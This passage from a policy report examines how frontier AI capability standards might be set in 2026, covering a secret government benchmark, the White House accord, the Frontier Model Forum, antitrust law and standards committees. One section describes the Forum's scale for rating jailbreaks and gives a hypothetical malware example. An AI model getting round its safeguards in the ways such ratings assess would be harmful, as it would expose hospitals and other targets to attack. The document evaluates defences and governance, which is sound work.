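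The comparison with Executive Order 14409 is imperfect. Companies built Dual_EC_DRBG into their products, whereas a bad benchmark would not give anyone a way into a developer's systems. It would more likely set the threshold in the wrong place or treat one company more leniently than another. But Shumow and Ferguson found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG within 14 months because NIST had published the method, and no outsider could do that for a classified benchmark. The reforms of 2014 to 2016 don't help, since they apply to NIST's cryptographic standards, and under the order NIST is only one of the offices that the security agencies consult.

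An NSA threshold may still work as an American security measure, but it is unlikely to become an international standard, because a foreign developer that failed the secret test could not check whether the test was fair.

### The September accord

The White House took a different approach. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump on how companies supervise themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcement. Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The table combines those dates with the four commitments, as described by Duball and in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*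 (2026).

| Commitment | Dates set on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and use, in areas such as cyber, biology and chemistry, and stop them from breaking into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
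| An independent external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to review compliance | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers biology and chemistry, which the executive order's benchmark does not. A company can't monitor its models in those areas without a way to measure what they can do, so the minimum standards could in principle become the first common capability standard.

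The six companies probably won't adopt common standards. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, does not name an author for the standards or say that they will be the same for all six. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. No supervised industry body exists to write them instead, because a draft order to create one has stalled. The deadline was also only 59 days after the meeting, with the holidays in between. That is enough time for a company to put existing policies into a new document, but hardly enough for six competitors to agree on a test.

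Separate standards would limit what the auditors can establish. An auditor compares what a company does with a written requirement. If the company wrote the requirement and also pays the auditor, a clean report shows only that the company met its own standard, and a developer with a lax standard could get one more easily than a developer with a strict one. The chemical makers' Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness. Companies are also to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which makes the problem worse.

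The accord still has some value. A board committee that has to review compliance will ask engineers questions they might not otherwise get, and auditors who saw several companies' standards could compare them if their contracts allowed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start". The White House could improve the accord without a new law or another meeting by asking the six companies to publish their standards in the same format.

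### What developers can learn about a secret threshold

The government has the common cyber measure that the six companies lack, but it can share only limited details with them. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn whether its model is covered. Officials could probably also describe the general skills they test and any weak safeguards they find. They can share the threshold itself only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know. Many AI researchers are not American citizens and generally can't get a clearance. A cleared employee who knows the threshold can't explain it to the colleagues who train the model, to an uncleared auditor, or to a customer.

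A developer therefore can't plan around the threshold and will find it hard to dispute a result. If its model failed because of a fault in the testing software, the developer may never see enough evidence to prove it. The order creates no rights enforceable in court and, unlike a consensus standard, doesn't provide for an appeal.

Even verdicts given without scores or explanations reveal something about the threshold. Suppose a developer has its own set of 100 hacking tasks and learns that a model that solves 40 of them is not covered, but a later one that solves 60 is. If its tasks measure roughly what the NSA's do, the developer now knows that the threshold is between those scores, and a verdict on a model that solves 50 would halve the range. After a few more releases, the developer would know the threshold fairly well. The agencies can keep the test tasks secret for a long time, but they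 can hide the threshold only by withholding verdicts or moving it. It might be better to publish an approximate threshold and keep only the tasks secret.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep their benchmarks classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A capability screen would be more useful than one based on computing power, because a small model trained well on security work can be more dangerous than a large general one. The screen should also err on the side of including too many models, since a false alarm causes a developer some delay, while a miss could put a covered model on sale with no review.

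The people who write an unclassified standard would need to know whether their test gives the same results as the classified one. Someone with access to both could run them on the same 20 models and publish how often the results matched, without revealing any tasks. The standard's writers would also need to be told when the classified threshold changes, or developers would keep using a public test that no longer matched it. An expert who does not work for the NSA should be able to inspect the classified benchmark and report publicly on whether it is sound.

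The agencies can make public judgements about secret evidence when they want to. In December 2026, after AI companies had found new ways to attack encryption, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office jointly stated that recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a separate release, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" and told agencies to upgrade. Both statements can be true, but a hospital's security manager would find it hard to tell from them how quickly to act. Even a shared scale with four or five levels would have helped.

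CAISI is the obvious office to compare the secret and public tests, because its agreements allow classified testing and its TRAINS taskforce includes the security agencies. But it would have to publish the comparison, and the reported ban on releasing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) would seem to rule that out.

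## The Frontier Model Forum and the limits of competition law

Developers don't need anyone's permission to publish what their own models can do, and they employ many of the people who know how to test those models. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. One of its three mandates is to help develop standards for frontier AI safety and security. But its members are competitors, so American competition law limits what they can agree there.

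### Members and money

Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named the same six companies in testimony to Congress in June 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees pay for its work and a board of their representatives oversees it. It has the tax status of a business association, so it could lobby, but it says it doesn't. If that is true, it avoids the conflict that discredited the American Petroleum Institute as a source of safety standards.

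Membership is open to companies whose general-purpose model outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum chose this definition to include more than the current leaders. But the threshold rises every year, so a company 18 months behind the leaders can't join, even though its model may have the capabilities that alarmed members 18 months earlier.

Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, would very probably qualify but is not on Meserole's list, and neither is any Chinese developer. A Forum standard would therefore cover most of the leading American models but leave out several that an attacker could use instead. Hospitals, banks and other buyers have no seats because they don't make models.

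### Reports, grants and private warnings

The Forum has published a series of reports on how developers should test their models, including ones on thresholds (February 2025), capability assessments (April 2025), and risk categories and thresholds (June 2025). Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standardised evaluation protocols among the aims of this work. The Forum also promises briefs there on "the tradeoffs associated with different capability thresholds". These would help a company choose a threshold, but companies could still choose different ones.

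The reports evidently did not lead to a common threshold, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels still differed more than a year after the last one.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists started in October 2023 with more than $10 million for outside researchers. The Forum described grants on biological risks in June 2025 and announced new grantees that December. This money can pay for better tests, though the initial sum is about what Congress gives CAISI each year.

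The information-sharing arrangement is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern" (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). These include capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and models acting on their own. Sharing is voluntary, and the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

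In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information under the agreement and that this had helped them make their models safer. The examples in its *Progress Update* are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. None is a capability of concern. A company has less reason to disclose such a capability, because rivals would learn how far ahead the company is.

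In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for clearer legal protection for sharing information. It also suggested that a developer could voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability. It separates such exchanges from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority, within a fixed time, what has already gone wrong. The distinction is useful, but it lets the developer decide when to give the earlier and more valuable warning.

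### Grading a jailbreak

The Forum's most specific document came out in November 2026. It is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, when they help with cyber attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak in four categories:

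- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that other tools would not
- capability scope, or how many kinds of attack it works for
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

Each of the four scores runs from 0 to 3, and together they produce a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak scores 0 for scope if it works for one action or target and can't be adapted, and 3 if it works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

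Suppose a jailbreak makes a model write excellent malware, but only for one brand of industrial controller. One company might call the jailbreak severe because it affects industrial controllers, while another might call it minor because it is so narrow. With the scale, both would score it high for gain and low for scope, and any remaining disagreement would be easier to find. O'Brien and colleagues had worried about officials using the same word for very different dangers, and the scale is a sensible remedy.

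But the scale measures weaknesses in safeguards, so it isn't yet a capability standard. It doesn't specify how many attempts or how much computing power the model gets, and a critical rating doesn't require a developer to do anything. More than three years after its founding, the Forum listed methods for assessing dangerous cyber capabilities as future work.

The scoring of capability gain also has two problems. A 0 means that the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools and models can do, while a 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards, so a complete jailbreak of a mediocre model seems to fit both. The baseline also changes over time. A jailbreak that scores 2 today could score 0 in 2028 if free models can do the same thing by then, even though it would harm a hospital just as much. The marginal-risk measure that the Forum wanted from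 NIST has the same weakness.

The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it advises against relying on the scale in the meantime. It invited comments until 21 December 2026. Five of the six members supplied statements supporting the launch. Meta, which has released models with open weights, did not. Users can strip the safeguards from such models, so a rating for jailbreaks may be less useful to Meta.

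### Conduct after the summer's incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a hard test of how Forum members deal with a dangerous capability. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The Forum's agreement gave Hugging Face no warning because it connects only members, and Hugging Face was not one. The November scale would not have rated the incident either, because OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards off for its evaluation and there was nothing to jailbreak.

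Members began to cooperate more closely afterwards, mostly in smaller groups. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a binding contract to test each other's models for weaknesses, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would have ordinary customer access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. This testing could produce better evidence than any report on good practice. But it would take place after release, when a warning is less useful to defenders, and outsiders would learn only what the companies chose to publish.

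Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a separate standards authority. They may want it for work the Forum was never meant to do, but they evidently don't think the Forum is enough. Although Anthropic belongs to the Forum, it decided that autumn not to give its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute before release.

### A body its members control

The best argument for the Forum is its members' technical knowledge. Security staff from several of the companies contributed to the jailbreak scale. A group of six should also agree faster than a national committee with hundreds of participants.

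The Frontier Model Forum has not been especially fast so far. The founders asked for a secure way to share information in July 2023, and members signed the agreement 20 months later. The jailbreak scale came 40 months after the founding, though the Forum did not work on it for all that time. NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework in 12 months. Six companies can be slow to agree when each has its own legal department and the subject is their unreleased products.

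Members also control the result. According to Longterm Wiki, the founding announcement promised an advisory board to guide strategy, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the board of company representatives. Outsiders can comment on the jailbreak scale, and the Forum will consider their comments "in consultation with our members", but it has not offered them a vote or an appeal. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* was glad that the Forum existed but could not tell whether or how it would enforce the sharing agreement, because the full text is not public.

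The Forum responds that it works with governments, universities and outside experts, and that its wide definition of a frontier model lets more companies contribute. This addresses the complaint about expertise better than the one about power, because a university biologist may improve a test for pathogens but can't outvote the board on a threshold.

The Forum therefore does well on technical knowledge but badly on independence and enforcement. Its published mandates give it no right to inspect a member's model. It could still write good first drafts of test methods for another body to adopt, since engineers elsewhere can check a method by running it.

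### What rivals may agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A successful private plaintiff can collect three times its damages, so companies have reason to be careful even when they expect to win.

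A shared test method carries little antitrust risk. If developers agree that a network-attack test needs 80 attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens, each can still build and sell whatever it likes. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, finds that American officials broadly accept joint testing and exchanges about threats under existing law. The risk comes from other topics the engineers might discuss, so when they meet about token budgets, they should not also discuss release dates or how much each company plans to spend on training.

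Shared thresholds carry more risk, and how much depends on what developers agree to do when a model reaches one. They can probably agree on what "level 3" means if each company decides for itself how to respond. If they agree that nobody may sell a level 3 model without certain safeguards, they have jointly set a condition on what reaches the market. That may be lawful and wise, but a rival could claim that they chose the condition to keep its models out. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, makes this objection to the developers' cooperation, arguing that a company that helps set a threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models.

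The fear has a precedent in an older industry. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to vote against approving plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that following the association's rules did not shield them from an antitrust suit by a plastic-conduit maker.

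A joint slowdown is the riskiest form of coordination under competition law because it looks like an agreement to limit output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The carmakers were accused of delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would slow down for the sake of safety, but the complaint in the carmakers' case was also that rivals had agreed not to compete.

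Competition law may prohibit an agreement among developers even if their motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that forbade its members to compete on price, rejecting its argument that competition would endanger the public by encouraging cheap engineering. Developers could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a safer model is a better product, so cooperation on safety benefits customers, but a court might not agree. A company that slows down on its own avoids these problems.

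### The protection for standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of some joint work. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the venture also notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple that amount.

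A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards development organisations. To qualify, a body has to follow the kind of procedures that produce a consensus standard. The Forum's board consists of its own paying members, so it would probably fail the requirement for a balance of interests, which would be enough to disqualify it. The amendment also protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in its work. If an OpenAI engineer helped a qualifying committee write a standard, the lower damages would apply to the committee but not to OpenAI.

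The developers might do better as a joint research venture. The act covers testing engineering techniques and exchanging research information, which fairly describes work on a common capability test. But it excludes agreements to restrict the members' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect the venture's secrets, so it doesn't cover most versions of a slowdown. Holland & Knight call the act's protection for such agreements "only partial", and a general slowdown may get almost none.

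### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Although narrow, this permission would cover the agreement with the greatest legal risk.

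Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he added, meaning that leading companies wanted to keep challengers out. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, made a similar complaint. Their suspicion is reasonable when a few large companies would write rules for everyone. It applies less to a common test that any developer can run, because a small company could use the results to show that its model was as safe as a large company's.

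On the same day, Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared the talks to cooperation among airlines. He and Amodei were probably discussing different things. The OpenAI talks appeared to be about safety cooperation and not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Lehane could therefore be right that those talks were lawful even if Amodei is right that a joint slowdown would need permission.

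The Justice Department was more welcoming than Ferguson. In March its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, had promised clearer guidance on collaborations (Eichelberger's *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (2026)). The department and the FTC had withdrawn their general guidelines on them in December 2024. In April Assefi was asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies copying their models, and he said that the department was monitoring information-sharing in AI (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

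On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, said the administration was considering an update to its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, which treats exchanging technical details about threats as unlikely to break the law. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and said none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

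### What has happened since

A private lawsuit followed within days. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that the plaintiffs accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. Publicly supporting the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. But the suit shows the limits of favorable guidance from Washington, which a court may find persuasive but doesn't have to follow when a customer sues.

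By 7 October developers had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse, though they too wanted structured safety talks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts about an exemption. Most opposed one, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would help. One expert suggested that a standards organisation could address the safety concerns under existing law.

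A narrower proposal in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over their systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The text has reportedly gone into the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun debating its version of that bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

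The same delay could end a protection that companies already have. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 includes antitrust protection for sharing vulnerabilities and incidents (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026)), but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. There is no equivalent protection for biology, so a developer with an alarming test result in that field has to rely on general antitrust law.

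*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes the Justice Department's 3 December guidance as advice on how companies should comply with existing law. The September dispute doesn't seem to have led to a waiver, but a capability standard doesn't need one. The Forum could send the department a draft test method, with rules on what its members may discuss, and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department would sue. In 2000 the department issued a favourable letter to an electricity research institute that wanted companies to share information about cyber threats.

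## Standards committees and technical consortia

The Frontier Model Forum is also backing a standard that outsiders can help write. In June 2026 the committee INCITS invited volunteers to work on this standard, project 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". If INCITS finishes it, it will be a consensus standard, written through an open procedure with a right of appeal, unlike the Forum's own documents.

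### INCITS 594

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. It leaves writing them to more than 240 organisations it has accredited, according to ANSI (2026). One of these is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS).

According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project covers the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and their risks to public safety and security, including advanced cyber and biological threats. It addresses the whole process of managing those risks, so capability testing will be only part of the text. Rohit Israni, who runs the company CertientAI, chairs the INCITS committee on AI.

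The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement. In July he moderated a panel on it with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. The conference agenda, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on the risk management processes that leading developers have published. The first draft will therefore probably start from documents by the Forum's members, even if they don't write it. That should save time, but it also gives the developers much of the advantage of writing it themselves.

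INCITS had probably approved the project, not the text, when the agenda listed the framework as "newly approved". According to the call for participants issued six weeks earlier, volunteers had yet to develop the text. The framework's provisional number ends in "202x", the usual placeholder for an unknown publication year, and ANSI's announcement includes no date for a draft or a vote.

Speakers at the July conference discussed how to use capability thresholds and threat modelling where there are no data on actual harm, and how to write a standard abstract enough to last (ANSI, *Accelerating the Digital Economy*, 2026). However, abstract wording lets developers interpret a standard differently. A rule that they must run "enough attempts to support their conclusions" would still be sound in 2036, but one company could run the network-attack test 10 times and another 80 times, and both could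 claim to comply.

### From notice to publication

An American standard begins with a public notice that gives interested parties 30 days to contact the committee. The procedure is the same for every subject. The notices appear in ANSI's bulletin, *Standards Action*. One July 2026 issue, for example, includes a plan to revise the test method for refrigerated drinks machines.

The committee then writes a draft, votes on it and opens it to public comment. It has to respond to every objection and show any unresolved ones to its members so that they can change their votes. Approval normally takes a two-thirds majority of those voting. Anyone who thinks the committee broke its rules can appeal. Finally, a panel at ANSI checks that the committee followed the procedure, but it doesn't judge the standard's quality.

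International standards go through a similar sequence with more votes. The table gives the usual times.

| Stage | American standard under ANSI's rules | International standard at ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 30 days' public notice | 12-week vote of member countries |
| Drafting | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, with 8 to 16 weeks for countries to comment on each committee draft |
| Main vote | Committee vote, with 30 to 60 days of public comment | 12 weeks |
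| Last step | ANSI checks the procedure | Final vote of 8 weeks, if the committee needs one |
| Usual total | One to three years | 18 months to three years |
| Review | Within five years | Within five years |

The fixed periods for an American standard add up to only two or three months. Committees spend most of their time writing the text and settling objections, so one whose members already agree can move quickly.

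Any American organisation with a material interest can join INCITS if it pays the fees and can spare someone to attend meetings. Each organisation has one vote, so a university department's vote counts as much as Microsoft's. ANSI also wants a balance of interests, and its usual test for a safety standard is that no single category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the votes. That rule should prevent a repeat of 1980, when steel companies packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

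The balance may be weaker than it looks. In a committee with 30 votes, the Forum's six members would be well under the limit. But a firm that resells a developer's models counts as a user, and a consultant who advises developers may count as a general interest, although both depend on developers for income. The hospitals and water companies that an attack would hit can also join, but few have staff who could spend two years debating frontier models.

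INCITS is also part of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that lobbies for technology companies. The American Petroleum Institute, which ANSI had also accredited, was in a similar position. Accreditation evidently doesn't stop an industry from writing standards that almost every company already meets, but it does give critics a vote, a written answer to their objections and a right to appeal.

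The procedure also makes INCITS much more likely than the Forum to qualify for the 2004 law that limits antitrust damages against standards organisations.

### The international committee

Israni's committee also decides how the United States votes on international AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. It dates from 2017, and ANSI provides its secretariat (ANSI, *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards*, 2026).

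Countries vote in SC 42, and companies take part through their national delegations. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The United States, home to most frontier developers, has one vote, as do Germany, Egypt, Brazil and India. SC 42 has broader participation than any other candidate can offer, which would make its tests easier for foreign governments to accept than tests from the US government.

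*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares a committee of this kind with a smaller group of like-minded governments. It rates the small group high on expertise and responsiveness but low on legitimacy, and suggests it for matters that depend on shared values and appetite for risk, such as safety thresholds for frontier models. That is probably right. Dozens of countries might agree on how to count successful attacks, but they would struggle to agree on how many deaths make a capability "high". Some would also be asked to approve a threshold for models their companies can't build.

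SC 42's most relevant project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on testing AI. It covers systems that answer written prompts in text, including ordinary language models. Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for Singapore's government, told a panel in India in February 2026 that she hoped to get work on testing methods through ISO within a year (Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026)). A general method for testing text answers would help with a biology questionnaire, but less with a 32-step network attack, where the model uses tools for hours and the result is a compromised network. SC 42 also has a newer item on AI safety, which might be a better place for such tests.

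The committee's best-known product so far is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates for it, according to speakers on the same panel. The certificate is evidence that a company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, but a company could hold it without knowing whether its latest model can write an exploit.

### Developers' frameworks against risk standards

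INCITS 594 has to combine developers' safety frameworks with the general risk standards that developed separately from them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's general risk management standard, its AI counterpart, a safety guide and a medical device standard. The comparison covers six parts of the risk management process, from assigning responsibility to treating the risk.

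This was a close reading without scores, and it covered what companies had published rather than what they did. Several of the 23 authors work for organisations that develop or promote standards, so they were likely to see value in standards. Some of the frameworks have changed since.

The two kinds of document have much in common. Both make a named person or group responsible, call for regular revision, and compare the results of an analysis with criteria set beforehand. The frameworks also contain useful practices that the general standards mostly lack. Microsoft, for example, looks first for early signs of a dangerous capability and assesses it more deeply only if it finds them. Some developers give a model extra tools during a test to see what customers might build with it. Several frameworks provide for outside testing, which the standards rarely mention.

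The conflicts start with the definition of "risk". ISO's general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while its medical standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. OpenAI uses marginal risk, and most of the other frameworks don't define the term. A committee that doesn't agree on a definition before drafting could spend months on disagreements that arise only because members use the word differently.

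The standards and frameworks also differ on how to find risks. The standards describe a search that should consider all plausible sources of harm and record what is unknown. The frameworks mostly start from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. Using a list is quicker and makes companies easier to compare, but companies may not test for dangers that aren't on it.

The hardest conflict is over thresholds. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. AI developers describe scenarios instead, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely connected a threshold to any likelihood or severity. As a result, nobody can tell whether a company's top level for biology represents the same amount of risk as its top level for cyber.

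A test score alone is not enough to estimate how many attacks to expect. Suppose 1,000 people want to release a pathogen, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one attack a decade. A laboratory test might give some idea of how much the model helps, but the number of people and their initial chance of success have to come from intelligence agencies, criminologists or guesswork. AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to aviation's records of millions of flights.

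It is too early to demand numerical thresholds, at least for biology. A standard could still require each developer to publish each assumption it used to get from its test score to its view of the risk. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company had assumed 100 would-be attackers and another 10,000, and dispute those figures.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) took a more quantitative approach, scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores make the companies easy to compare, but someone has to choose the weights, and a consensus committee's choice would be more defensible than a single research group's.

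### Whether committees are too slow

The obvious objection to INCITS and SC 42 is that models will advance faster than they can write standards. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold during an 18-month standards project and about 200-fold during a three-year one. The trend can't be relied on for that long, but even much slower progress would be a problem.

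Events in 2026 already show how quickly AI capabilities can outpace a standards committee. Mythos Preview's score on the institute's network attack doubled in about a month, which is shorter than many public comment periods. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating 11 weeks after ANSI called for volunteers for INCITS 594. If a committee had put a pass mark in its draft in June, it would have had to reconsider it before most of its members had met.

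*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, found that few firms adopt formal AI standards, because they face a patchwork of faster, unofficial industry frameworks. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, writes formal standards itself, so this finding goes against its own interest.

The objection is much weaker for text that doesn't depend on how capable models are. Meserole told the February panel that standards for a process can stay useful as models advance, while specific evaluations need updating. ISO's general risk standard came out in 2009 and wasn't revised until 2018. A rule that testers must report the conditions of each test would have been as useful for GPT-4 as it is for Astra. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already proposes a list of such conditions for outside evaluations, including the tools a model had and the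 methods testers used to draw out its abilities.

Standards bodies know that their slowness is a problem. At ANSI's July summit, the heads of several of them discussed how to move faster without giving up balance and due process, and agreed that the consequences of a mistake should influence the pace (ANSI (2026)). For frontier AI, this could justify moving either faster or more slowly, since a late threshold and a bad one could each be disastrous.

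The summit also heard about two faster methods. NIST writes "zero drafts" and collects comments on them before a formal committee starts work. The Frontier Model Forum commented on the outline of one, about testing, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). The electrical manufacturers' association releases provisional guidance to the market while the full process continues. Either method could save INCITS several months, though a zero draft also moves some important decisions to a stage where nobody has a vote.

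A better solution would be to split the document. INCITS could agree on terms, reporting rules and how to choose a threshold, and refer to a separate list of tests that another body updates every few months. ANSI's rules allow something close to this, because a committee can put a standard under continuous maintenance and issue amendments between editions. But whoever maintained the list would hold most of the power, since changing the tests can change which models cross a threshold even if the standard stays the same.

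### MLCommons

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, could maintain such a list. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests that chip makers and cloud companies have used since 2018 to compare how fast their machines run AI models. MLCommons runs new rounds of MLPerf every year and drops tests that have become too easy, a routine that a capability test would also need.

Rebecca Weiss, the director of MLCommons, told the February panel that a benchmark consists of a taxonomy of what to measure, a set of data, and a system for judging the answers. It estimates how likely a particular behaviour is under stated conditions. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she added that MLCommons won't declare a system safe, because each buyer has to decide what likelihood is good enough. She also thought that industry shouldn't settle that question alone.

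MLCommons published the first full version of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. The benchmark sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, including weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Other AI models evaluate the answers, and the tested system gets one of five grades from poor to excellent.

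AILuminate is therefore close to a working common test, but it measures how often a model gives answers it should have refused, not whether the model has dual-use capabilities. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses gets the same score as one that can't answer chemistry questions at all. That is fine for a buyer who wants a well-behaved chatbot, but a government worried about someone stealing the model or getting around its safeguards needs to tell the two apart.

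MLCommons would have to build a different test, run it on models with their safeguards off, and protect test tasks that are more dangerous than offensive questions. It has no clearance to handle classified weapons data and no right to access unreleased models. Many of its members make or sell AI, so it would have to guard against the same conflicts of interest as the Forum. It is best placed to test released models and publish the testing software, with CAISI or the UK institute supplying the sensitive tasks.

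### The Appia Foundation

On 17 June 2026, the day after ANSI's call for volunteers, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, announced the Appia Foundation. Appia will write criteria that auditors can use to check whether an AI system conforms to existing standards. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes this as a "connecting layer" between international standards and practical assessments. Appia won't set capability thresholds, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it will test models itself.

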